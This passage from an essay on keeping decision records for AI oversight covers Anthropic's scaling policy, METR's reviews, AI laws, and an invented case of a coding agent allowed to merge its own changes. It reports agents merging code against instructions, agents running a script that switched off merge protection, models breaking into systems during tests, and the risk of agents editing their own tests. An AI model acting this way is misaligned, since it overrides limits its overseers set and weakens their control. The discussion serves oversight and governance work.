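Anthropic recommends re-testing mainly to find out what developers can stop doing. But a new model can also make an exemption less safe. If a team let an agent run outside the sandbox because it was too weak to break into other systems, switching to a more capable model could immediately make that reason false, even if nobody changed the exemption. Teams should therefore review exemptions and accepted risks, as well as restrictions, when the model changes.

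These methods cover different failures, and a short record can use all of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each rule an owner, a reason, the failure it should prevent, a trigger for review and a condition for deletion. For the credentials.txt alert, this might become:

```
Decision: No alert when the testing agent opens credentials.txt.
Premise: The file holds only dummy passwords for a test server.
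Reconsider if: The file changes (automatic comparison every hour).
Reconsider when: A new model runs the testing agent.
Reconsider by: 1 December 2027.
If nobody responds within a day: Switch the alert back on.
Owner: Head of monitoring.
```

The hourly comparison is the most valuable line because it would detect a colleague adding a real password, the weakness the original analyst recorded, without anyone having to remember the decision. It wouldn't detect a colleague copying real customer data onto the test server, because the file would stay the same even though its dummy passwords now protected something valuable. Nobody wrote down that the decision assumed an empty server, so the best chance of noticing the copied data is for someone to ask at the review date what has changed.

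## Can a successor or outsider challenge the decision from the record?

The record for the credentials.txt alert now includes a premise, several triggers for review and an owner. But if the new analyst objects that the team should have moved the file, the head of monitoring can still acknowledge her objection without acting on it.

A successful challenge needs five things:

1. The challenger knows that the decision exists. An alert that never goes off gives no sign that somebody switched it off.
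2. They can see the reasons and the evidence. "The file holds only dummy passwords" is a reason, and the result of the analyst's check is evidence for it.
3. They have a right to object, without needing the decision-maker's permission or fearing punishment.
4. Someone has a duty to reply by a certain date and explain the answer.
5. Someone who hears the objection has the power to reverse the decision.

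Better records and AI search can supply the reasons and evidence for a decision, but who may object, who must reply and who can reverse it depends on how an organization distributes authority. The record for credentials.txt has a rule for when a review date passes without a response, but none for when nobody responds to the new analyst.

A duty to reply could become a burden if every newcomer reopened every old decision. A team could limit this by asking objectors to identify a false premise, new evidence, or a rejected option that now looks better. If the record already answers the objection, the owner can reply in two minutes by quoting the record. The new analyst's objection would fail this test today because moving the file would still break two other tools, but it would pass once the team retires those tools.

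A more serious worry is that people will stop writing honestly if they expect others to use the record against them. The best evidence on this comes from AI developers, several of which publish rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use or release.

### What Anthropic's policy gives a challenger

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why. It must also review past decisions. For example, if Anthropic began using a powerful model internally between two reports, the next report must describe how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable in light of new information.

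Anthropic's specialists draft the report and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. They must send the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Directors can therefore read objections that the chief executive rejected.

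The policy gives different people different means of challenging a decision:

| What a challenge needs | Anthropic employee | Outside reviewer | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the decision exists | Receives a lightly redacted report, if they have regular clearance | Receives the sections under review | Can read a public version that discloses each redaction |
| Reasons and evidence | At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report | Receives everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons | Sees what is left after redaction |
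| Right to object | Can report breaches of the policy, and may be able to comment on drafts | Publishes a commentary | Can object publicly, but has no formal channel |
| Duty to reply | Anthropic must investigate reports of breaches | Anthropic expects to answer questions, but has no stated duty to answer criticisms | None |

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally keep the power to reverse the decision. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models make the extra risk small.

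The main gap is that Anthropic's policy doesn't entitle employees to an answer if they believe the company followed every rule and still misjudged the risk. They can say so when Anthropic asks for comments on a draft, but the company doesn't have to reply. The policy goes further for reported breaches, which Anthropic promises to investigate promptly. It also promises to document what it finds, update the board every quarter and protect reporting employees from retaliation. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

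Successors may also see less than they used to. In April 2026 the policy promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. The July version promises them to at least 200 employees, because some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The change is reasonable and still leaves many potential critics. However, the policy doesn't guarantee access for people who inherit a decision, so someone could take over a safeguard with only a redacted account of why it exists.

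The policy requires a full external review only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version couldn't judge the conclusions. The first condition depends on the company's own judgment, but the Trust can find by itself that the second is met. The Trust can also ask for a review when neither condition holds. It hadn't asked for one for the August 2026 report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

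When a full review does happen, the terms are good. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve their selection. They comment on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted material bears on their disagreements with the company. They can publish criticism of Anthropic as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

Anthropic's planned central logs of critical AI development could eventually give insiders more evidence, but the policy sets no period for keeping them.

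### Two reasons in a public changelog

Anthropic also publishes a list of changes to the policy, usually with a short explanation of each. Some explanations are specific enough for an outsider to challenge.

In May 2025 Anthropic decided that one of its security standards didn't have to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders, partly because only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of it. Fourteen months later it cited its own growth as a reason for restricting who could read unredacted reports. Anyone who reads both entries can ask whether the number of employees who could steal a model is still small. An outsider can ask such a precise question only because Anthropic wrote down the premise. The number may still be small, since a company can hire thousands of people without giving them access to its models.

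The entry for May 2026 is much less useful. It reports that Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give such groups significant help, but concluded that they don't meet the new threshold.

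That makes the reason for the change important. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. Anthropic may have had a good technical reason, and the August report includes a section on the change. But the changelog entry doesn't list the options the company rejected, so a reader can't use it to judge whether Mowshowitz is right.

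Anthropic has also admitted mistakes in its updates. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The admissions are welcome, but we can't infer much from them about how candid a company will be when the truth is more embarrassing.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

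Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework, which the company promises to investigate.

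The right to request a summary is useful to a successor who knows what to ask for. Anthropic sends its reports to staff, so an employee might discover a decision they had never heard of. OpenAI's promise to record its advisory group's reasoning directly addresses the problem of people leaving.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) concentrates on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. When a model reaches certain capability levels, the company reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before releasing the model and before some large internal deployments. The framework assigns decisions to the company's governance bodies but gives much less detail about how an employee could read the reasoning behind them and object to it.

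On paper, then, Anthropic makes the most specific commitments about who can see its reasoning. But companies may treat dissent better or worse than their published procedures, or lack of them, suggest. Outsiders have also had some access at other companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those it notes.

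### What happened when METR objected

METR's repeated reviews of Anthropic are the best public record of an outsider challenging an AI developer's reasoning. In October 2025, METR reviewed a report on the risk that Anthropic's models would commit sabotage (METR, 2025). Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, then more private evidence when METR followed up on the arguments. The report and the review each went through several revisions as a result. METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance.

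In May 2026 METR published a more critical review of a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR found that the section didn't adequately support this conclusion.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also raised an objection that better survey results wouldn't have answered. It argued that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely, and that this could be dangerous too.

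METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report, but other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic's published reasons were therefore inadequate, even though METR accepted the conclusion. A successor with only the report might have trusted the survey, or rejected the conclusion because of the survey's faults, and either would have been a mistake.

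The challenge led to changes. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and published a second review on that basis. In that review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence but still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

The updated review also points to a way evidence can be missing without any redaction. The section relied heavily on private tests, internal monitoring and the full survey results, which Anthropic had summarized or left out. METR didn't assess whether leaving them out was appropriate, because Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in a public report, but that rule doesn't help when the evidence was never put in the report.

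### A verdict without most of the evidence

In November 2026 METR had much more access, though it could publish far less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

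Anthropic's reason has some merit. Publishing the details of a faster way to improve AI could help other companies speed up too, which might increase the danger that METR was investigating. METR had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

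Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence they are missing, but they can't challenge METR's interpretation of it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another expert who saw the same evidence might interpret it differently.

The assessment also led to a rare comparison between what a company wrote privately and what it told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic acknowledged in its public August report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

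METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was, which someone would need to know to challenge the conclusion.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In its separate review of the August report, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" had little reason to suspect that the question was close.

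This is evidence that a document meant for outsiders can be less candid than the private version. It is only one case, and Anthropic gave competition, not lawsuits, as its reason for withholding information. The case also supports keeping a private version, because METR could read the doubts Anthropic had written down and then object to the public wording.

A company's control over publication doesn't always weaken a review. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the publication process. Still, METR could publish only under terms it had negotiated with Anthropic. A less confident reviewer might soften a criticism before anyone asked, and a redaction summary wouldn't show that change.

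People without an agreement have much less leverage. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic hadn't fully answered about incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. One was whether the company could now confirm that the three incidents it had reported were the only ones, a good question because Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth. A member of Congress can draw attention to such questions, but a letter alone doesn't compel an answer.

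### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

Nobody can challenge an exemption they don't know about, such as the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters that lasted until April 2026 on its contractor platforms. The company disclosed the gap in its August Risk Report.

The immediate cause was the flag meant only for internal use. The Next Web's account of the report gives no sign that there was once a good reason for applying the flag to contractors that was later lost. Nobody may ever have decided to exempt them. The gap was a safeguard failure that went unnoticed for eleven months, rather than a failure of organizational memory, and better records of past decisions might not have prevented it.

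Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk in its February report, which it published while the gap was still open. If the report had listed each group that could use the models and the safeguards that applied to it, a reader might have asked how the company knew that the filters worked for contractors. Even a blank entry under a group's safeguards would have given someone a reason to check.

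The omission mattered because outside companies vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of those companies couldn't have screened out people who wanted to build such weapons. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it reviewed the transcripts, but it concluded that other undiscovered problems of the same kind were more likely.

The company then raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. A recurring report makes it possible to correct an earlier rating in this way. If the company had assessed only August's models, the February rating would have stood, and later readers wouldn't have known that the company had changed its mind. But Anthropic's staff had to find the problem first, because the policy's requirement to review past decisions couldn't help with an exemption that nobody had recognized as one.

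### What the law requires developers to keep

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes safety frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws require more documentation than most organizations would produce voluntarily, but they give successors few rights to use it.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

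The law therefore requires reasons for changing the framework and for hiding information. It doesn't require a full rationale, including the premises and rejected options, for each oversight decision. An engineer could exempt an agent from a sandbox without creating any document that the law covers.

SB 53 includes a narrow duty to reply. Large developers must give employees who assess or manage the most serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers and violations, and must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and response. Few of the people who inherit oversight decisions will qualify, and disagreement with a predecessor's judgment usually won't count as a danger or a violation. But any organization could copy the monthly update for ordinary objections.

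The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The state amended the act in March 2026 to follow California's law much more closely, so companies should check the amended text before relying on an older summary that mentions this rule. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

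The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a rationale. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose AI models on the European market have had to maintain technical documentation that covers the main design choices, including "the rationale and assumptions made". The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Companies with older models have until August 2027 to comply.

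The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Companies that follow it keep each model's documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. For the most powerful models, they also send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risk and describes how the company decided to go ahead. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

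If people left at the constant rate that SignalFire's figures imply for OpenAI, only about 14% of the original staff would remain after ten years. Everyone who wrote the documents could easily be gone by then. The EU rules give the AI Office a right to see the documents but don't give one to the company's future employees, so a successor would still depend on the company's own rules for access.

All of these provisions apply to companies that develop powerful models, not to a business that uses somebody else's model to run a customer-service agent. If that business wants to know in five years why it accepted the risk of a $50 refund, it will have to choose to keep the reasons.

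### Candor and liability

Lawyers have good reason to worry about written admissions of risk. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. The evidence included crash tests that had revealed the danger to the fuel tank, and estimates of how little it would have cost Ford to reduce that danger. A product manager could be creating the same kind of evidence by recording that instructions hidden in an email might trick an AI agent.

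But having no written reason may look worse in court. If a company has to show that it acted with reasonable care, a record that it considered the attack, limited refunds to $50 and tested the limit could help its defense. A record hurts most when it describes a serious danger that the company then ignored. Supporters of candid records can fairly reply that the mistake was ignoring the danger, but this won't reassure a manager who lacks the authority or budget to fix it.

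Fear of lawsuits may not be the main reason people leave out weaknesses. *A survey of architecture design rationale* (Tang, Babar and colleagues, 2006) asked software architects which parts of their reasoning they recorded. A design's weaknesses were among the elements that the 81 respondents documented least. Ordinary software seldom leads to the sort of lawsuit that Ford faced, so other explanations seem at least as likely. Architects may want to present a chosen design favorably, or may see little point in describing its faults once the decision is made.

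The survey relied on architects' self-reports and concerned software design, not AI oversight. But its findings are consistent with the NASA managers' reluctance to write about their failures. If people leave out weaknesses even where lawsuits are rare, legal protection alone won't make them candid. Someone also has to ask about weaknesses and treat people decently when they report them.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it protects reasonable statements made in good faith. This should discourage a company from publishing claims that its private records contradict. It could also encourage vagueness, because "we take this risk seriously" is hard to prove false.

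The disagreement over who should see a record depends partly on how often managers would describe a weakness and how often suitable challengers would read about it, and nobody has measured either. Suppose 100 decisions to accept a risk each have a serious weakness. If only colleagues can read the records, managers might describe the weakness in 60 of them, and somebody willing and able to challenge the decision might read a third of those, giving 20 informed challenges. If the records are public, managers might describe only 25 of the weaknesses, but suitable challengers might read 80% of those, also giving 20. A small change in any of these assumed rates would make one policy produce more informed challenges than the other.

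Keeping two versions can avoid some of this trade-off. The full version stays inside the company, and outsiders get a redacted one. The redacted version may give a different impression from the full one, as happened with Anthropic's factor of two, so an independent reviewer needs to read both. The reviewer could count the serious weaknesses in each. If the full version lists 20, the redacted version lists 12 and the company has disclosed redactions covering another 5, 3 are missing without explanation. The company should have to account for those 3, even if it can't reveal what they are.

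Careful wording also helps. The entry "The $50 limit applies to each refund. Nothing limits the number of refunds in a day" shows a successor what to fix. It is as candid as "We know this agent is dangerous," which would alarm a lawyer and give a successor almost no information. The company could also have seen from the more specific entry that an attacker might trick the agent into making 10,000 refunds. If the next line gives the owner's reply and the date when a daily limit took effect, the record becomes much less embarrassing to produce in court.

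## One agent permission followed over five years

The case in this section is invented. A company with 60 employees sells appointment software to dental clinics. In January 2027 it lets its coding agent merge low-risk changes, which means the agent adds them to the product without a person reviewing them first. An invented case can show how the parts of a decision record work together and where they fail, but not how often things go wrong.

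Real companies already grant this kind of permission. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has merged more than 331,000 changes after automated checks. Meta adopted it because people could no longer keep up with the code AI was producing. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its maintainers. The programmer Simon Willison reports that an agent lands 65% of the product changes for the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while people still review critical changes.

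### Which decisions deserve a record

The company's engineers make dozens of small oversight decisions a day, each time clicking "approve" when the agent asks for permission to run a command. Individual approvals seldom contain a reason worth keeping. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of such prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97%.

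Most of those commands are probably routine, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. But Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers caught it. About 17% caught it early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting an automated replacement for the prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and people with something to lose may do better. But they would have to do much better before a successor could learn anything from a click on "approve".

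People who are careful in other ways also click through prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

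Suppose an engineer answers 100 prompts a day for 220 days a year. Spending one minute explaining each answer would take 367 hours a year, and in most of the notes the engineer would write that the command looked fine.

Anthropic's users gave plans more thought than single requests, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent showed them and 3% of the requests. Someone who rejects a plan probably has a reason, and it usually fits in one line. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Such a rule can replace thousands of future prompts, and nobody will look at the commands it allows. The company therefore writes full records for its policies on what the agent may do without asking, and none for ordinary approvals.

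A policy also needs a written scope, because people and software can easily treat an old approval as broader than it was. Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

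### When twenty minutes of writing pays

Writing a record breaks even when

*p* = *C* ÷ (*A* × *R*)

where *p* is the chance that somebody will need the reason, *C* is the time it takes to write the record, *A* is the chance that the record has the answer, and *R* is the time it would take to reconstruct the reason without it.

Suppose writing the record takes 20 minutes and reconstructing the reason takes 10 hours (600 minutes). For *A*, the company uses 41%, the share of questions that the documents answered in Karsenty's study. The record is then worth writing if the chance that somebody will need the reason is higher than 20 ÷ (0.41 × 600), or about 8%.

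All three inputs are assumptions. The 41% is a share of questions rather than the chance that one record saves all ten hours. The table varies one input at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even chance of need |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The record answers 20% of questions | 17% |
| The record answers 80% of questions | 4% |
| Writing takes an hour | 24% |
| Reconstruction takes 2 hours | 41% |
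| Reconstruction takes 40 hours | 2% |
| AI reconstructs the reason in 30 minutes | 163%, so the record pays only if people need it at least twice |

If AI search works well, the time saved won't justify most records. But a missing reason can also lead to a mistake. Suppose a successor without the real reason has a 5% chance of making an error that takes 400 hours to repair. That adds an expected 20 hours of repair work each time somebody needs the reason. If AI search takes 30 minutes but doesn't prevent the error, the break-even chance falls to about 4%.

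The reason for the merge permission is clearly worth recording. Over five years, staff will leave, the company will change models and customers will ask how it reviews code, so somebody will almost certainly need it. The case for recording why an alert was dismissed is less clear. If reconstructing the reason would take two hours, a 20-minute record is worth writing if there is at least a 41% chance that someone will use it, while a one-minute note needs only a 2% chance.

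### The record

Marta, the engineer who proposed the permission, writes this:

```
DECISION: The coding agent may merge its own low-risk changes
without human review. Approved by the technical director,
11 January 2027.

The permission covers help pages, translations and removal of unused code, up to 100 lines. It never covers tests, merge settings, payments or patient data. The server enforces these limits.

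OWNER: Release manager.

Three alternatives were rejected. When a person reviewed everything, changes waited two days and reviewers were skimming. When a second AI approved changes in a trial, it passed 5 of the 6 faulty ones. Waiting a day before merging was rejected because clinics need corrections sooner.

EVIDENCE: From October to December 2026, people reviewed 212 such
changes. They corrected 6. None would have harmed a clinic.

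PREMISES:
1. Tests fail if the agent removes code that is in use.
2. The agent merges about 20 changes a week, so the release
   manager can read them all on Friday.

STRONGEST OBJECTION (Tom, support): 212 changes are too few to
reveal a rare, serious fault. Reply: We can undo any merge in ten
minutes.

The owner reconsiders the permission if the agent merges more than 40 changes in a week, if a merge harms a clinic, when the model changes, and in any case by 11 January 2029. If the owner doesn't respond within five days, human review resumes.

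TO CHALLENGE: Comment below with a false premise, new evidence or
a rejected option that now looks better. The owner replies in
writing within ten working days.
```

### Which lines rest on evidence

The permission's scope has the best support. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that having a person read every line limits an agent's output to what people can review, and recommends matching the review to the risk. Some changes still need a person's approval. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

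The ban on editing tests and merge settings matters because an agent that can change the checks can make them meaningless. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that between 43% and 56% of agents' proposals that changed both application code and deployment infrastructure were merged without human inspection. Meta's system doesn't automatically merge changes from any set of agent instructions with "test" in its name, so that agents can't alter the test infrastructure without human oversight.

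Experience at two small companies supports having the server enforce the limits. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a written rule that agents must never merge changes, which an agent broke in September. Four days later Grazier turned the rule into a server permission, and no agent had merged anything between then and mid-November, when the article came out. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) covers twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup where coding agents worked through employees' accounts. One agent merged two changes despite instructions to do research and take no action.

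The agent can read Marta's record but can't edit it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi similarly let agents add log entries freely but required explicit approval for them to change a rule.

Marta's evidence is thin. If one change in 71 harmed a clinic, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 212 changes. At 20 merges a week, that rate would mean a harmful change about every three and a half weeks, so Tom has a point. Meta has far more data. Its engineers reverse automatically reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the automatically reviewed changes cause production incidents a fiftieth as often. But the system is meant to select safe changes, so their rates should be lower even if the automated review adds nothing.

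The rest is based on judgment. No study shows that 40 merges is the right trigger, that five and ten days are the right deadlines, or that naming an owner by role works better than naming a person, and nobody has tested the whole combination.

### October 2027: the author leaves

The following history compares three versions of the company. The first has Marta's record and ordinary logs, the second has only the logs, and the third has only what colleagues remember.

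Marta takes a job elsewhere. Her successor, Daniel, wants the agent to merge larger changes and suggests having a second AI approve them. In the first company, he reads the record and learns within minutes that Marta tried this and how badly it went. He asks the release manager for the six faulty changes and keeps them so he can repeat the trial when a better model comes out.

In the company with only logs, the settings history shows Marta's name, the date and the folders that the agent may change. Marta deleted the scratch copy of the product that she used for her trial. She discussed the results with the coding agent, but Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, as Manji learned when trying to study older work. An AI search finds complaints about slow reviews and correctly concludes that the company wanted to speed them up. It finds nothing about the second AI, so Daniel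 spends a week setting up the trial again.

In the company that relies on memory, Tom recalls that somebody tried an AI reviewer and "it was useless". That is enough to discourage Daniel, but he can't tell from it when to try again. Marta could tell him more than the record contains, if he can reach her. Colleagues may be less help with the code itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code and that the team has said nobody keeps a complete mental model of it.

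### May 2028: a new model breaks a premise

The company moves the agent to a new model. The agent now makes fewer mistakes per change but works much faster, and merges rise from 20 a week to 160. The release manager can't read 160 changes on a Friday, so the second premise is false.

The record requires a review when the model changes, and the server's weekly count sets off another alert. The release manager decides to read 40 randomly chosen changes each week and to have a second AI read all of them. She tests that AI on the six faulty changes Daniel kept, and it catches all six. Marta had rejected this option, but it has since become useful. However, an AI that misses 39% of faults would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six.

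Her own reading is now a weaker check. If three of the week's 160 changes are faulty, her sample has a 58% chance of including at least one of them. She adds these limits to the record and raises the trigger to 200 merges a week.

If the company has only a log, it can see that the number of merges is rising steeply. Every change stays within the permitted folders and passes its tests. An AI that compares the merges with the settings finds no violation, because the settings don't include the Friday reading.

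With only memory to rely on, the release manager still notices the problem in the first week, perhaps before any software would, because her Friday task now takes several days. She might raise the alarm, but after 16 months of reading changes that were nearly all fine, she may well start to skim instead. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of automation erodes the skills that overseers need.

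### January 2029: the owner's job no longer exists

In November 2028 the company abolishes the post of release manager and divides the work between two team leads. Neither takes on the Friday reading, so it stops in all three versions of the company, and nobody updates the record.

The permission's review falls due on 11 January, and the reminder goes to a mailbox that nobody opens. Five days later the server restores human review of changes, as the record requires, and a queue builds up. A platform engineer who can edit the settings moves the permission's review date to 2031. The queue clears, but nobody has reconsidered the permission.

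The automatic return to human review helped somewhat by revealing that the owner was missing. But the engineer who noticed could remove the review requirement without addressing the reason for it. People and agents with this kind of access do use it under pressure. During an emergency at Bashi AI, agents ran a script that repeatedly switched off part of the merge protection, merged a change and switched the protection back on.

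The companies without a record have no scheduled review, so the permission continues. The former release manager remembers why she used to read the changes, but nobody asks her.

A second owner might have prevented this, or a rule that whoever abolishes a post must search the decision records for it. Neither is foolproof. The same reorganization could abolish both owners' posts, for example. The platform engineer should also have needed someone else's approval to change the date.

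### September 2029: a new reviewer objects

Leila, a new reviewer, finds that the agent has deleted code that two clinics use once a year to prepare tax reports. The tests passed because none of them covered that code.

She restores the code and reads the record. The first premise is false, and the problem affects any code that runs too rarely for the tests to cover it. She follows the instructions in the record and posts a comment explaining this. The release manager is responsible for replying but doesn't, and nobody else replies because it isn't their job.

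If Leila had only the log, she would see the merge and the passed tests, restore the code and ask for one more test. She couldn't tell from the log that the company's case for letting the agent delete code depended on the tests. If she had only her colleagues' memories, someone might assure her, as Marta had concluded, that the agent merges only harmless changes, but Leila wouldn't have the premises she would need to question that conclusion.

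The record helps Leila make a better objection but doesn't get her an answer. In a similar case at Bashi AI, a reviewer approved two of the agents' changes "with one precondition", that the team fix a figure that could otherwise be mistaken for a valid one. The platform recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix.

In January 2030, nine other clinics can't prepare their tax reports because the agent has deleted more of the code that runs once a year. Harm to a clinic is one of the record's triggers for review, and this time the technical director investigates. She finds Leila's comment, now four months old. She takes over as owner, ends the agent's permission to delete code and adds a line to the record: "If nobody replies within ten working days, the disputed kind of change goes back to human review."

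Marta could have written that line in 2027, but she worried that anyone could then stop the agent by complaining. Returning only the disputed kind of change to human review reduces that risk, because an objection to deleted code wouldn't delay translations.

### June 2030: a premise that nobody wrote down

In late 2028 the support team launched a chatbot that answers clinics' questions from the help pages. In June 2030 the coding agent rewrites a help page and wrongly tells readers that they can delete a duplicate patient entry without losing its appointments. The second AI misses the error. The chatbot gives the same advice to 30 clinics before one complains.

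Marta had assumed that only people would read the help pages, and that they would probably notice strange advice before acting on it. She didn't write these assumptions down because in January 2027 no software read the pages. Her reply to Tom's objection also fails, because undoing the merge corrects the help page but doesn't restore the appointments.

None of the triggers in the record covers the launch of a chatbot. An AI searching the logs might have found the connection if somebody had asked which programs use the files that the agent can change without review, but nobody had a reason to ask. The connection was more likely to be found from memory, because Tom knew about the merge permission and a colleague on his team had built the chatbot. They might have worked it out over lunch.

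The review due in January 2029 would have been a good time to ask what had started using these files since the last review. The technical director adds that question to the record and removes help pages from the agent's scope until a person checks the pages the chatbot uses.

### January 2032: an outside audit

A hospital group is considering buying the software and hires an auditor to examine how the company controls changes. The auditor uses SOC 2, a common standard for protecting customers' data, under which companies should authorize, test and approve changes.

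Bashi AI was preparing for an audit of this kind when Manji, its technical lead, studied its records. Over two weeks, all 263 merges into the main product, excluding routine bot updates, had an approval from an account other than the author's. But 71 of them (27%) had only approvals that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had decided some of the approvals that agents submitted this way and left others to the agents. Nobody recorded which were which, and the paper concludes that the decisions "cannot be reconstructed now".

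The dental software company avoids that problem by giving its agent a separate account. The auditor gets different answers in the three versions of the company.

| Question | With the record and logs | With only a log | With only memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who let the agent merge without review? | The technical director, through an account that no agent can use | Marta's account changed the setting | "Marta, I think" |
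| Why did the company consider this safe? | A trial of 212 changes, two premises and a reply to Tom's objection | An AI search suggests that reviews were slow | "Nothing had gone wrong" |
| Did each change stay within the limits? | The record states the limits, and the log has the merges to check against them | The log has the merges and past settings | Nobody can say |
| Did anyone reconsider the permission? | Yes, in 2028 and 2030, but in 2029 somebody only moved the date | The settings changed several times, for unknown reasons | "We talked about it when the model changed" |

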